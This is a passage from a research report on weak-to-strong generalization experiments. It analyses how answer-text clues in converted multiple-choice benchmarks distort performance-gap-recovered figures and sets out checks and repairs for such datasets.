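| Items that show the phrase, all with label 0 | 11% | 11% |
| Accuracy of always answering "wrong" | 53% | 54% |
| Accuracy of answering "wrong" to the phrase and "correct" to everything else | 58% | 56% |

The special rule in the code makes the phrase a perfect signal, but it doesn't raise the accuracy of the strategy in the last row. That strategy would still score 58% on the training set if the code treated every question alike and the phrase could appear with label 1. It would fail on every question whose correct answer is the phrase, whether the item showed the phrase with label 1 or another option with label 0. The all-pairs method, with one randomly chosen distractor per question, also gives 58%. The clue comes mainly from the dataset, so a more careful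 coin flip wouldn't remove it.

Converting the questions makes this clue more useful. In the original format, someone who rules out the phrase still has to choose among three options, so guessing accuracy rises only from 25% to about 28%. In the converted format, the phrase alone is enough to answer the item.

The phrase probably also explains much of the difference in length between correct and wrong answers. It has only six tokens, counting the full stop, and makes up about 22% of the wrong options but 7% of the correct ones. If the published averages include it, removing it would shrink the difference from 0.5 tokens to about 0.1.

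Lang and colleagues built on this code, so their CosmosQA items probably contain the clue. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, they report a PGR of 27% for the confidence loss and 35% for their own method. GPT-2 could easily learn to reject a fixed phrase, so the clue may have raised the supervisor's accuracy as well as the student's.

### Answering from the options alone

Researchers usually look for clues in multiple-choice datasets by hiding the question and asking a model to choose among the options. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur and colleagues did this with four language models on HellaSwag, the science questions of ARC and the exam questions of MMLU. The models received 5 to 25 worked examples in the prompt but no further training. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, they did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer letter. The 70-billion-parameter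 version of LLaMA-2 had the largest advantage, 33 percentage points on HellaSwag. Without the question, larger versions of LLaMA-2 also did better than smaller ones.

Balepur and colleagues checked whether the models had memorized the benchmarks. They gave the models each question with four identical copies of the correct answer, with four empty options or with no options, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. Accuracy stayed close to the baseline.

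They also trained a smaller model, T5-Large, on options without questions. Huang and colleagues had done the same with BERT on CosmosQA. Chance is 25% on all three benchmarks in this table:

| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy from the options alone |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | T5-Large, trained | 72.1% |
| HellaSwag | LLaMA-2 70B, prompted | 58.5% |
| CosmosQA | BERT, trained | 40.3% |
| ARC | T5-Large, trained | Close to chance |

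On HellaSwag, training helped T5 beat a much larger model that saw only ten examples. On ARC, training on the options didn't help T5, although large models did better than chance. Balepur and colleagues conclude that on ARC the large models must have used knowledge from pretraining, while HellaSwag contains patterns that a smaller model can learn from the data.

BERT scored 40.3% on CosmosQA from the answers alone, well above the 28% that comes from ruling out "None of the above", so the answers must contain other clues. When BERT also saw the question, but not the paragraph, its accuracy rose to 55.9%, compared with 67.1% for the full input. Much of that rise may come from common sense about which answers are plausible, which is partly what the dataset is meant to test.

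The models behind these figures could compare four options, so none of the figures is an answer-only baseline for converted items. Under the signal detection model's assumptions, 72.1% on four options would correspond to roughly 78% on balanced single items, and 40.3% to roughly 60%. These estimates are too high if a model relied on comparisons such as finding the odd one out. They can be too low for a clue like "None of the above", which is more useful in the converted format.

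Another experiment by Balepur and colleagues is the closest published test to a converted item. They showed three of the models one option at a time, without the question, and asked whether it was true or false. They turned these judgments into a four-option score. A model got 1 point for accepting only the correct answer, a share of the point if it also accepted others, and 0 if it accepted only wrong ones. Rejecting every option counted as a guess and scored 0.25.

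On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower when they saw one option at a time than when they saw all four together, so part of their earlier success came from comparing options. On HellaSwag, LLaMA-2 also scored lower with one ending at a time, but Mixtral and Phi-2 scored higher. For those two models, the clues in single endings were enough, so converting HellaSwag to yes/no questions would offer little protection against those clues.

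The four-option score can't be converted back into accuracy on balanced items. For example, a model that accepts 60% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones is 60% accurate and would score about 0.35. A model that accepts 20% of correct answers and no wrong ones has the same accuracy but would score 0.40.

### Guessing the question

A model that does well without seeing the question may be inferring the question from the options rather than using a superficial clue. Given the options "soda can", "motor oil", "medicine" and "Styrofoam plate", it might work out that the question is about recycling and then answer that question properly.

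Balepur and colleagues asked LLaMA-2 to guess the question from the answer options and then answer its own question. They examined 43 ARC cases in which the model chose the correct answer and its invented question had an answer among the options. In 42% of them, the invented question had the same meaning as the original.

*BenchMarker* makes this distinction in its audit. Three strong models try to answer each question from the options alone and guess what the question was. An item counts as having a shortcut only if the models choose the correct answer and a judge model finds that the guessed question doesn't match the real one. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the second condition lowered the share of items counted as having a shortcut from 83% to 6%. On HellaSwag, the share was still 31%. Human annotators agreed with the judge model on 82% of a validation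 sample.

The 6% figure probably understates how many TruthfulQA items contain usable clues. The audit found 47% of the items online, so the models may have remembered some of the questions. More importantly, even if a strong model can reconstruct the question, a weaker model might still use a simpler pattern in the same options. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that Qwen3-4B, a fairly small model, reached 83% on a revised version of TruthfulQA after fine-tuning on the options alone. This suggests that the options contain patterns a model can learn.

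Reconstruction is less of a concern for converted datasets, because the question is already part of the item and it is hard to tell from a single answer such as "electrons" which question it belongs to.

### Do models use these clues when they can read the question?

A model that can answer without seeing the question may still rely on the question when it is available. Balepur and Rudinger (2024) investigated this in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* They started with 7,611 questions from six datasets, including OpenBookQA, PIQA and Social IQa, and looked for pairs in which each question's correct answer meant nearly the same as one of the other question's distractors. They then gave both questions the same two options. For example, both might have the options "the sun" and "the rain", with "the sun" correct for one question and "the rain" correct for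 the other. A model that ignores the questions must choose the same option both times, so it gets exactly half right.

The search produced a test set of 820 questions. Three graduate students compared 50 of them with randomly paired questions and found the distractors in the new set significantly more plausible.

Balepur and Rudinger tested 12 language models on the original questions and the new set, this time showing both the question and the options. The models ranked nearly the same on both sets, whereas any that owed their high scores to clues in the options should have ranked lower on the new set. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.88 with five examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. Only three or four of the 66 pairs of models changed order.

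This is good evidence that none of the models ranked highly mainly by exploiting the options, but weaker evidence that clues had no effect on accuracy. If clues had added five points to every model's score, the ranking would have stayed the same. PGR depends on the accuracies themselves, so a ranking can't show whether clues affect weak-to-strong results. Comparing accuracy on the two sets directly wouldn't show this either, because the original questions have up to eight options and the new ones have two.

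Fine-tuning is another reason for caution, because the models in a weak-to-strong experiment usually train on thousands of examples. The 12 models saw at most ten, too few to learn subtle regularities of a dataset. T5's result on HellaSwag shows how much a model can learn from the options through fine-tuning, but T5 never saw the questions, so it had nothing else to learn from. A model fine-tuned on both questions and options may use the question where it can and rely on clues where it can't. A small supervisor that knows little about the subject would then rely on clues more than a large model does.

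No answer-only baselines appear to have been published for the converted datasets in weak-to-strong research. Burns and colleagues describe their data preparation without mentioning a test with the question removed. Such a test would require only one extra training run per dataset.

Ordinary differences in answer length or wording are unlikely to explain EleutherAI's near-perfect OpenBookQA scores. Even on HellaSwag, a trained model that saw only the endings got more than a quarter of the questions wrong. An almost perfect score from a small supervisor suggests a more direct signal, such as formatting that differs between correct and wrong items. Printing a few dozen converted items of each class might be enough to find it.

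## What happens when both models can use the same clue

All three models in a weak-to-strong experiment can learn a clue in the answer text. The weak supervisor and the strong ceiling learn it from true labels. The strong student learns it from the supervisor's labels, which follow the clue more closely than the true labels do because the supervisor relies on it when it can't work out the answer. The student may copy this reliance on the clue or use information from pretraining instead.

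### A worked example

If a model knows a share $k$ of the items and is right on a share $c$ of the others, its accuracy is

$$k + (1-k)\,c$$

Suppose the weak supervisor can answer 40% of the items correctly without guessing, the strong ceiling can answer 90%, and both guess on the rest. With $c = 0.5$, they score 70% and 95%. If both models follow a clue that is right 60% of the time instead of guessing, they score 76% and 96%, and the gap shrinks from 25 points to 20. A student with 85% accuracy has a PGR of 60% without the clue and 45% with it.

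The student's accuracy may change too, however. Without the clue, a score of 85% means that the student uses its knowledge on 70% of the items and guesses on the other 30%. If it followed the clue on that 30%, it would score 88%, and its PGR would still be 60%. In general, if all three models follow the clue when they don't use knowledge, $c$ cancels out:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{k_{\text{student}} - k_{\text{weak}}}{k_{\text{ceiling}} - k_{\text{weak}}}$$

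A PGR of 45% could therefore come from two different students. One uses its knowledge on 70% of the items and ignores the clue, so it misses the points the other models gain from it. The other follows the clue on some items it could have answered, and uses its knowledge on only 62.5%. Both score 85%. On a test set where the clue is right only half the time, the student that ignores the clue would still score 85%, for a PGR of 60%. The student that follows it would score 81%, for a PGR of 45%.

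### Why weak labels can favor the clue

In the example, the clue misleads on 40% of the items. The supervisor can answer two fifths of those without the clue and gets the rest wrong, so all its errors are on items where the clue misleads. The table shows how well three kinds of student would match the supervisor's hard labels, assuming that the strong model can also answer every item the supervisor can answer without the clue.

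| What the student does | Agreement with weak labels | True accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the clue on every item | 84% | 60% | −80% |
| Copies the supervisor exactly | 100% | 76% | 0% |
| Uses all its knowledge, and the clue elsewhere | 80% | 96% | 100% |

A student can match the weak labels better by using only the shared clue than by also using its knowledge of the subject. This happens whenever the supervisor has less than half of the student's knowledge, because the supervisor's labels then follow the clue on most of the items where the clue conflicts with what the student has learned.

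Without the clue, the supervisor's errors come from random guessing. A student that uses all its knowledge matches 70% of the weak labels. No rule could do better on new items, so training does not favor any other rule.

Soft labels reduce the problem if the supervisor is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right. When the clue is its only evidence, it would then give the suggested answer a probability of only 0.6. On items where the clue misleads, the average probability of the true label would be $0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.64$, so the labels would favor the truth on average. Rounding the labels to 0 or 1 removes this protection. Burns and colleagues describe their weak labels as typically well calibrated, which may have helped their students.

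### How much students copy

An experimenter can calculate how many of the supervisor's errors a student copied from three numbers measured on the test set: the supervisor's accuracy $w$, the student's accuracy $s$ and their agreement $A$. With two classes,

$$\text{share of errors copied} = \frac{1 + A - s - w}{2(1-w)}$$

For example, if the supervisor scores 70%, the student scores 80% and they agree on 80% of the items, the student has copied half of the supervisor's errors.

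Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to fit the labels. They suggest that the errors of smaller pretrained models may be hard for larger pretrained models to fit, at least with limited fine-tuning data. The confidence loss further reduced students' agreement with their supervisors, mainly on items the supervisors had got wrong. In a few cases, the student agreed with the true labels more often than with its supervisor.

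These results are encouraging, but they depend on what kind of errors the supervisor makes. Burns and colleagues tested this on SciQ with linear classifiers trained on features from a mid-sized language model. The supervisor used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's predictions exactly. When trained on the supervisor's labels, the student scored little better than the supervisor. When they instead trained it on true labels, with enough flipped at random to match the supervisor's accuracy, the student was much more accurate than its labels.

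They also combined the two kinds of error by adding random flips to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features. The student recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy, so it filtered out the noise but kept the systematic errors, the kind a clue produces.

In another experiment, language models were fine-tuned on several sets of artificial labels, all with the same error rate as a real weak model. PGR varied widely across the sets. Students learned errors on the longest items much faster than they learned a real supervisor's errors. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

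The test with the longest items most closely resembles a length clue, but Burns and colleagues flipped the true labels of those items, so a student would have to work out the right answer and then reverse it. A supervisor that relied on length would label every long answer correct, which is probably easier to copy.

The most extreme test added a sentence stating the supervisor's verdict to every item. Average PGR fell from around 20% on the original tasks to 0.2% with plain training, and from around 80% to about 5% with the confidence loss. A student that can easily predict its supervisor's labels may therefore learn almost nothing else, although few clues in answer texts would be nearly as informative as this one.

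### Research on spurious features

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied what happens when a misleading feature is more common in one part of the data than in another. Let $\eta_\ell$, $\eta_u$ and $\eta_t$ be the shares of items on which the clue misleads in the supervisor's training data, the student's training data and the test data. In their regression model, if the student has plenty of data and represents the clue very differently from its supervisor, the two models' errors are proportional to

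$$\text{supervisor: } p + m(\eta_t - \eta_\ell)^2 \qquad \text{student: } 1 + m(\eta_u - \eta_\ell)^2$$

Here $p$ is at least 2 and grows with the complexity of the supervisor's representation of the clue, and $m$ measures how sharply that representation separates misleading items from the rest. If the clue misleads equally often in both training sets, the student's second term is zero and the student always does better. If the clue misleads on 40% of the supervisor's training items, 10% of the student's and 50% of the test items, the supervisor's error is $p + 0.01m$ and the student's is $1 + 0.09m$. The student then does worse if $m$ is larger than $12.5(p-1)$.

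Experiments on four image datasets gave similar results. In one of them, the background matched the type of bird in 95% of images. When the supervisor trained on the original, skewed data, students gained most if their own data was equally skewed, and less if it was more balanced.

Splitting a converted dataset at random gives both halves about the same share of misleading items, which is the favorable case. Removing a clue only from the strong half could make the student's gain smaller, so it is safer to clean the whole dataset before splitting it. But Liu and colleagues trained only the final layer of image models, and language models fine-tuned on text may behave differently.

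A clue can also help the student. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) divides the patterns in a dataset into easy ones, which both models can use, and hard ones, which only the strong model can use. On items with both, the supervisor gives accurate labels because of the easy pattern, and the student can use those labels to learn the hard one. The student can then answer items that have only the hard pattern. Shin and colleagues found that weak-to-strong gains tended to rise with the number of items that had both patterns.

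In Shin and colleagues' model, the hard items lack the easy pattern, so the supervisor labels them unreliably. A clue such as answer length, by contrast, is present in every item and points to the wrong answer in many of them, which makes the supervisor's errors predictable.

In the released code's version of CosmosQA, the answer "None of the above choices" is always wrong, so a model can reject it without reading the passage. These items therefore teach the student little. If all three models get them right, every accuracy gap shrinks by about 11% and PGR stays the same.

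### Small gaps make PGR unstable

As a clue becomes more reliable, the supervisor catches up with the ceiling and the denominator of PGR shrinks. If $G$ is the gap, $P$ the PGR, and $\sigma_w$, $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_c$ the standard errors of the supervisor's, student's and ceiling's accuracies, the standard error of PGR is approximately

$$\frac{1}{G}\sqrt{\sigma_s^2 + P^2\sigma_c^2 + (1-P)^2\sigma_w^2}$$

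The table applies this to the worked example with 1,000 test items. The student uses its knowledge on 70% of the items and the clue on the rest, so its true PGR is 60% in every row.

| Clue is right | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Gap | Standard error of PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 85% | 95% | 25 points | 5 points |
| 60% | 76% | 88% | 96% | 20 points | 6 points |
| 90% | 94% | 97% | 99% | 5 points | 13 points |
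| 99% | 99.4% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.5 points | 41 points |

The formula treats the three models' errors as independent. All three models answer the same test questions, so their errors probably overlap and the real uncertainty is somewhat smaller.

When the supervisor and the ceiling model have almost the same true accuracy, noise alone can produce a respectable PGR. Suppose all three models have the same true accuracy, and their measured accuracies differ only by independent, normally distributed noise of equal size. The student's measured accuracy is then as likely to be above the midpoint between the other two as below it, so the median PGR over many runs is 50%, not zero. The plotting notebook that Burns and colleagues released leaves out pairs of models in which the supervisor scored at least as high as the ceiling. This avoids negative denominators, but the median of the remaining pairs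 would still be 50%.

### EleutherAI's near-perfect scores

EleutherAI avoided this problem by excluding OpenBookQA and three ETHICS datasets, where all three models had an AUC above 0.999. Excluding them did not explain how a supervisor with half a billion parameters could do so well.

Under the signal detection model, an AUC of 0.999 corresponds to about 98.6% accuracy on balanced items and 99.7% on four-option questions. The Allen Institute for AI reports that strong neural baselines scored around 50% on OpenBookQA, which would correspond to an AUC of about 0.72. Those baselines are old, but it seems very unlikely that such a small model could answer nearly every question correctly.

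Simple word matching is also an unlikely explanation, because the dataset includes only questions that a retrieval program and a word co-occurrence program both answered incorrectly.

Overlap between the training and test sets could explain the scores only if nearly every test item also appeared in the training set. This might happen if a program repeated a small dataset to reach a target size before splitting it.

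A simpler explanation would be a fault that put the label into the text or formatted correct and wrong items differently. It would give all three models the same near-perfect signal, and the student would train on almost perfect labels. It could also explain the ETHICS results. Those datasets have quite different formats from OpenBookQA, so it would be a strange coincidence if each had its own almost perfect clue in the wording.

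The cause of the scores is unknown. The code that Burns and colleagues released converts only SciQ, BoolQ, CosmosQA, a set of Amazon reviews and Anthropic's preference data, so EleutherAI must have used other code for OpenBookQA and ETHICS. EleutherAI's write-up doesn't explain the scores either.

EleutherAI noticed these datasets because the scores were almost perfect. It would not have noticed a clue that raised the supervisor's score from 70% to 76%, and would have kept the dataset among the 21 it used for its other comparisons.

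### Comparing PGR across papers

SciQ, BoolQ and CosmosQA appear in several studies, but their published PGRs are hard to compare. Burns and colleagues' plots don't name the datasets, and EleutherAI's PGRs are based on AUC. EleutherAI also trained for three epochs using LoRA, a method that updates only a small set of added weights, and included the confidence loss by default. Lang and colleagues report named results based on accuracy, with Qwen-14B as the student:

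| Dataset | Supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR, plain training | PGR, confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | GPT-2 | 64.7% | 93.4% | 46% | 61% |
| SciQ | Qwen-1.8B | 83.8% | 93.4% | 45% | 59% |
| BoolQ | GPT-2 | 64.9% | 89.9% | 4% | −11% |
| BoolQ | Qwen-1.8B | 78.9% | 89.9% | 18% | 33% |
| CosmosQA | GPT-2 | 67.2% | 89.7% | 21% | 27% |
| CosmosQA | Qwen-1.8B | 79.1% | 89.7% | 21% | 21% |

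The conversion is the same for both supervisors, so it can't explain the differences between their results. On BoolQ, changing the supervisor raised PGR with the confidence loss by 44 points. On SciQ, PGR barely changed even though the gap shrank by two thirds. A difference of 10 or 20 points between two papers that used different models is therefore weak evidence about their conversions.

Lang and colleagues almost certainly made their items with the released code's one-draw method, although they describe keeping equal numbers of correct and wrong answers for each question. The method they describe would give SciQ 2,000 test items, and about half of the accuracy percentages should then have a 5 in the second decimal place. But all 17 SciQ accuracies in their main results are multiples of 0.1%, as they would be with 1,000 items. Similarly, all 17 CosmosQA accuracies correspond to a whole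 number of right answers out of 2,985, the size of the public validation set.

The same arithmetic suggests that BoolQ wasn't balanced. Of its 17 accuracies, 15 fit a test set of 3,269 items, one fewer than the full validation set, and the other two are off by 0.01 points. If so, answering yes every time would have scored about 62%.

In that case, "yes" works like a clue that is right 62% of the time. By the formula from the worked example, GPT-2's accuracy of 64.9% means it solved only about 8% of the items without the clue, while the ceiling model solved 73%. GPT-2's labels would have mostly trained the student to answer "yes", which fits the PGR of 4%. Qwen-1.8B solved about 44%, more than half the ceiling's share, and PGR was higher. The formula is crude, and two supervisors are too few to confirm this explanation, but the explanation fits the results without assuming that reading comprehension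 is unusually hard to transfer.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two researchers spent seven days improving four of the most promising earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap, with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat supervising Qwen3-4B-Base. That is about half of the SciQ figure for plain training, but the project used different models and didn't use converted question-answering benchmarks. Isolating the effect of the conversion would require training the same models in the same way on two versions of one dataset, which no published study appears to have done.

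### Clues as a model of human bias

One argument for leaving the clues in is that people who evaluate AI systems also make systematic errors. They may prefer long or confident answers when they can't judge the content. Removing the clues would make the supervisor's errors closer to random. Burns and colleagues note that random errors are a poor model of human supervision, and their experiments suggest that students overcome such errors most easily. A dataset without clues could therefore make weak-to-strong generalization look easier than it will be in practice.

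They also warn that future models may be very good at imitating people, since they will have learned a lot about human behavior in pretraining. Today's student models may find a small model's errors harder to predict, so a clue that is easy to copy could bring the experiment closer to the situation it is meant to represent.

This is a good argument for studying systematic errors, but accidental clues are a poor way to do it. A clue in a benchmark also predicts the true labels in the test set, so a student gains accuracy by following it. A student that copied an evaluator's preference for long answers would gain nothing if length were unrelated to correctness. The clue is also about equally reliable in both halves, and Liu and colleagues expect students to do best in that case. Unless someone has measured the clue, we can't tell whether a low PGR came from copied bias or from a student that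 ignored the clue and missed the accuracy it would have gained.

Adding a known bias to the weak labels would be more informative. An experimenter could start with a dataset in which answer length doesn't predict the label, make the supervisor favor long answers by a chosen amount, and test all the models against the true labels. Following the bias would then not improve the student's test accuracy, and the experimenter could measure how strong the bias must be before the student copies it.

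## Checking and repairing a converted dataset

An experimenter can find most flaws in a converted dataset before training the strong student. The checks need only the converted items, the supervisor and a few small classifiers.

### The audit in order

The cheapest checks come first, because an early failure often explains a later one.

| Check | Result on clean data | What a failure usually means |
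|---|---|---|
| Share of positives in each part | 50%; with coin flips, within about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of that | A filter or labeling rule removed more of one class |
| Questions and passages that appear in two parts | None | Leakage |
| Answer strings that appear in two parts | Some, but a string's usual label in one part doesn't predict its label in the other | Recurring answers give away labels |
| Length-only classifier | About 50% | Correct and wrong answers differ in length |
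| Answer-only classifier | About 50% | Wording or plausibility gives away labels |
| Question-only classifier | About 50% | Above 50%, the topic predicts the label; below 50%, siblings with opposite labels are in different parts |
| Weak-label accuracy on the strong half, minus the supervisor's test accuracy | About 0 | Leakage between the halves, or a test set of different difficulty |

Class shares should come from the final files, after all filtering. Counting topics is also useful because many benchmark files are not in random order. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, released a Ukrainian exam for judges in which 74% of the first 2,000 items are about administrative law. A test set taken from the first rows would mostly cover that one subject.

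Exact matching finds repeated questions and passages but misses paraphrases. To look for those, the experimenter can pair each test question with its most similar training question, sort the pairs by similarity and read the top fifty. Lavertu and colleagues used the same nearest-neighbor measure to compare how much their peptide splits leaked.

The experimenter trains each of the three classifiers on the weak half with true labels and scores it on the test set. Scoring the question-only classifier on the strong half too helps detect pairs that were split between the weak and strong halves.

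Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, offer a ready-made answer-only check. They trained a logistic regression on six features of the answer text:

- whether it opens with a negation
- how many negations it contains
- how much it hedges
- its word count
- the average length of its tokens
- the ratio of distinct tokens to all tokens

On the two-answer version of TruthfulQA, this classifier was right 68.9% of the time without seeing the questions. Negation was the main clue. According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

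The six features barely predicted the labels in PIQA (AUC 0.509) and did somewhat better in MultiRC (AUC at least 0.578). On OpenBookQA they were about as accurate as always giving the more common label, so they don't help explain EleutherAI's near-perfect scores.

In a finite sample, the classifier's score normally differs somewhat from 50%. To measure how much it differs by chance alone, Namjoo and colleagues swapped the labels within randomly chosen pairs and reran the classifier many times.

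A simple classifier can also miss clues that a language model would find. On Ovcharov's four-option exam, no rule based on length or position scored above 30.1%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 38.3% with the question hidden. The experimenter should therefore fine-tune both the small and the large model on answers alone. If only the large model beats chance, the clue raises the ceiling but not the supervisor's accuracy, which widens the gap between them.

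The last check compares the accuracy of the weak labels with the supervisor's test accuracy. With 5,000 items in the strong half, 1,000 in the test set and accuracy near 70%, the standard error of the difference is 1.6 points if the items are independent. A difference of more than about 3 points needs an explanation. This check requires true labels for the strong half, but the student never sees them.

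### Does the model use the clue when it can read the question?

A high answer-only score shows that the answers contain a clue, but a model that can also read the question may not use it. Deleting the question from the trained model's input can't conclusively show whether it does, because the model never saw such inputs in training and may behave oddly.

In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) replace one part of the input instead. On a converted SciQ item, the experimenter would take a question-answer pair that the model accepts, keep the answer and substitute a question from another item. If the model still accepts the pair, it is relying on the answer. For example, "alpha decay" correctly answers a question about the least dangerous kind of radioactive decay, but not one about what forms when nitrogen oxides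 dissolve in rain.

Their results show why the answer-only score is a poor substitute for this test. On the inference dataset MNLI, models given only the second statement reached 61.7%, against 35.4% for always giving the most common label. Models trained on both statements often ignored the first too, changing only 47% to 82% of their predictions when the experimenters replaced it. On the reading-comprehension set SQuAD 2.0, a question-only model scored 98.5%, yet models trained on the full input changed at least 97% of their predictions when the passage changed. Low scores were more informative, because models nearly always used the full input when the partial-input model scored within 10 points of the most common label's share.

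The test assumes that the swap makes the answer wrong. Elazar and colleagues checked 50 swapped examples per dataset by hand and found that this was true for 92% to 100% of them. They dropped another dataset, SNLI, because it was true for only 70% of its examples. Many CosmosQA questions are so alike that the answer may still be correct after one is swapped for another, so it makes more sense to swap the passage in that dataset.

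A model can also pass by checking only whether the question and answer share a topic, because a random question is usually on a different topic. Choosing a replacement on the same topic makes the test harder but requires checking more of the labels.

A second version of the test shuffles the questions but keeps the original labels, and measures how far performance falls. In a clean dataset, a model's AUC on the shuffled items should be 0.5, because neither the random question nor the answer text carries information about the original label. AUC is better than accuracy here because a good model will reject nearly all the mismatched items, so its accuracy will be about 50% whether or not it prefers some answers to others.

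Shao (2026), in *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence*, uses this design to audit benchmarks whose labels come from rules or other imperfect sources. The audit keeps each question and label fixed, shuffles the evidence across items and records the drop in accuracy:

| Dataset | Drop with logistic regression | Drop with fine-tuned transformers |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −1 point | 26 to 37 points |
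| FEVER | 13 points | 63 to 68 points |
| HotpotQA, reconstructed | About 0 | About 0 |

The logistic regression was too weak to use the evidence in SNLI, so an audit with only that classifier would have wrongly suggested that the evidence doesn't matter. The HotpotQA result is also misleading. Of the 600 test labels, 578 were the same, so a model could score 96% by always giving that label. Shao used eight shuffles and recommends at least 20.

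The test should be run on the supervisor, student and ceiling models, because a weak-to-strong experiment deliberately uses a supervisor with weak reading comprehension. It would be especially useful on BoolQ, where shuffling the passages could show whether GPT-2's labels depend on them at all.

### Matching and reusing answers

If length is the problem, the experimenter can pair each question with the distractor closest in length to the correct answer. This keeps every item but reduces variety, and it can't help when every distractor is much shorter. The closest distractor may also be unusually easy or contain another clue.

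TruthfulQA illustrates the last risk. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) reported that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version with the question hidden. The benchmark's creators responded with the two-answer version. According to *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, they picked the wrong answers by hand and kept them similar to the correct ones in format and length where possible. Namjoo and colleagues found the negation clue in this repaired version.

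Writing new distractors brings other problems. MMLU-Pro added distractors written by language models to make the exam benchmark MMLU harder. Balepur and colleagues' *BenchMarker* audit estimated that the share of questions with implausible distractors rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with more than one correct answer from 10% to 22%. A distractor that is actually correct does more damage after conversion, because it becomes an item with the wrong label. When Ovcharov had distractors rewritten, accuracy with the question hidden fell to 16.8%, well below the 25% expected by chance. The correct answers had become recognizable in a new way, which a model could exploit by avoiding the options that looked right.

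A stronger repair uses each answer as both a correct and a wrong one. Suppose answer $A_1$ is correct for question $Q_1$ and wrong for $Q_2$, while $A_2$ is correct for $Q_2$ and wrong for $Q_1$:

| | $A_1$ | $A_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $Q_1$ | 1 | 0 |
| $Q_2$ | 0 | 1 |

Each group of four items pairs two questions with the same two answers, and each answer is correct for only one of the questions. A rule that uses only the answer gives the same verdict to both items with that answer, so it gets exactly one of them right. A rule that uses only the question likewise gets exactly one of the two items with that question right. Both rules therefore score 50%, whatever clues the texts contain. All four items have to stay in the same part of the data.

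This design makes the dataset much smaller. Balepur and Rudinger's contrast set, which has this design, keeps only 820 of 7,611 questions, even though they searched for the largest possible set of pairs. At the same rate, SciQ's training questions would yield about 1,260 usable questions, or 2,520 items, which is plenty for a test set but small for training.

A variant that takes less work creates extra wrong items by pairing correct answers with random other questions. Elazar and colleagues added similarly mismatched examples to the MNLI training data, and T5-large's rate of changed predictions rose from 71.5% to 99.7% with no loss of accuracy. In a converted dataset, though, random mismatches would teach a model to check whether the answer fits the question's topic, which is much easier than checking whether the answer is correct.

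### Filtering items that a model solves without the question

A program can do the filtering, but removing every item a classifier solves creates a new clue, because a classifier gets half of two-class items right by luck. For example, if answer length predicts the right label on 60 of 100 items and the experimenter removes all 60, length predicts the wrong label on the remaining 40. A model that learned to choose the opposite label would score 100% on them. Removing only 20 of the 60 leaves 40 items where length is right and 40 where it is wrong, so length no longer predicts the label.

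Namjoo and colleagues avoid this by removing one pair at a time. Their program finds the pair that most reinforces the clues, deletes it and refits the classifier, repeating these steps until the AUC falls to a chosen target. It then restores any deleted pairs that don't push the AUC back over the target. With a target of 0.53, it kept 476 of TruthfulQA's 790 pairs.

There is some evidence that this changes what models learn. Namjoo and colleagues trained classifiers on representations from nine language models and tested them on new pairs in which the false answer had the negations, hedging and extra length. After training on the full dataset, five of the nine scored below 50%. Training on the cleaned set significantly improved five of them. The one based on Llama-3.2-3B went from 26.7% to 45.0%, still worse than guessing. On naturally written questions, the cleaned set made no significant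 difference to any of the nine. Passing the six-feature check is also little evidence that other clues are absent, since the program chose the pairs to pass it.

If a language model does the filtering, the result depends heavily on which model is used. Ovcharov dropped every exam question that Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly in at least five of eight attempts with the question hidden. This removed a third of the exam, and Haiku's accuracy on the rest fell to 20.4%. GPT-5.6, which was not used for filtering, still correctly answered 51.5% of the remaining items without seeing the questions. Most of the other models were close to chance after Ovcharov corrected for their bias toward certain answer positions. Filtering with a small supervisor could therefore leave in the clues that only the strong model can use.

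Filtering can also penalize the model used as the filter. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used 18 models to filter four datasets, including CosmosQA and Social IQa, removing items that were easy for a model given the full input, not just the answers. Nearly every model fell several places in the ranking when the filter used the same pretrained model. On the two datasets with several human labels per item, stronger filters also kept more of the items that people disagreed about.

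This bias affects PGR. Suppose the supervisor, student and ceiling score 70%, 80% and 90%, for a PGR of 50%. If a filter built on the supervisor's base model lowers only the supervisor's score, to 65%, PGR rises to 60%. If a filter built on the strong model instead lowers the student to 75% and the ceiling to 85%, PGR falls to 33%. Filtering with several unrelated models would reduce the problem, but Phang and colleagues note that it would still favor examples with contested labels.

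### Separate scores where the clue misleads

The experimenter can also keep every item and report two scores, one for items on which the clue points to the right label and one for items on which it misleads. This distinguishes students that look identical overall. In the earlier worked example, the clue was right 60% of the time and two different students scored 85%:

| | Clue is right | Clue misleads | Overall | Average of the two groups |
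|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 100% | 40% | 76% | 70% |
| Student that ignores the clue | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Student that follows the clue | 100% | 62.5% | 85% | 81% |
| Ceiling | 100% | 90% | 96% | 95% |

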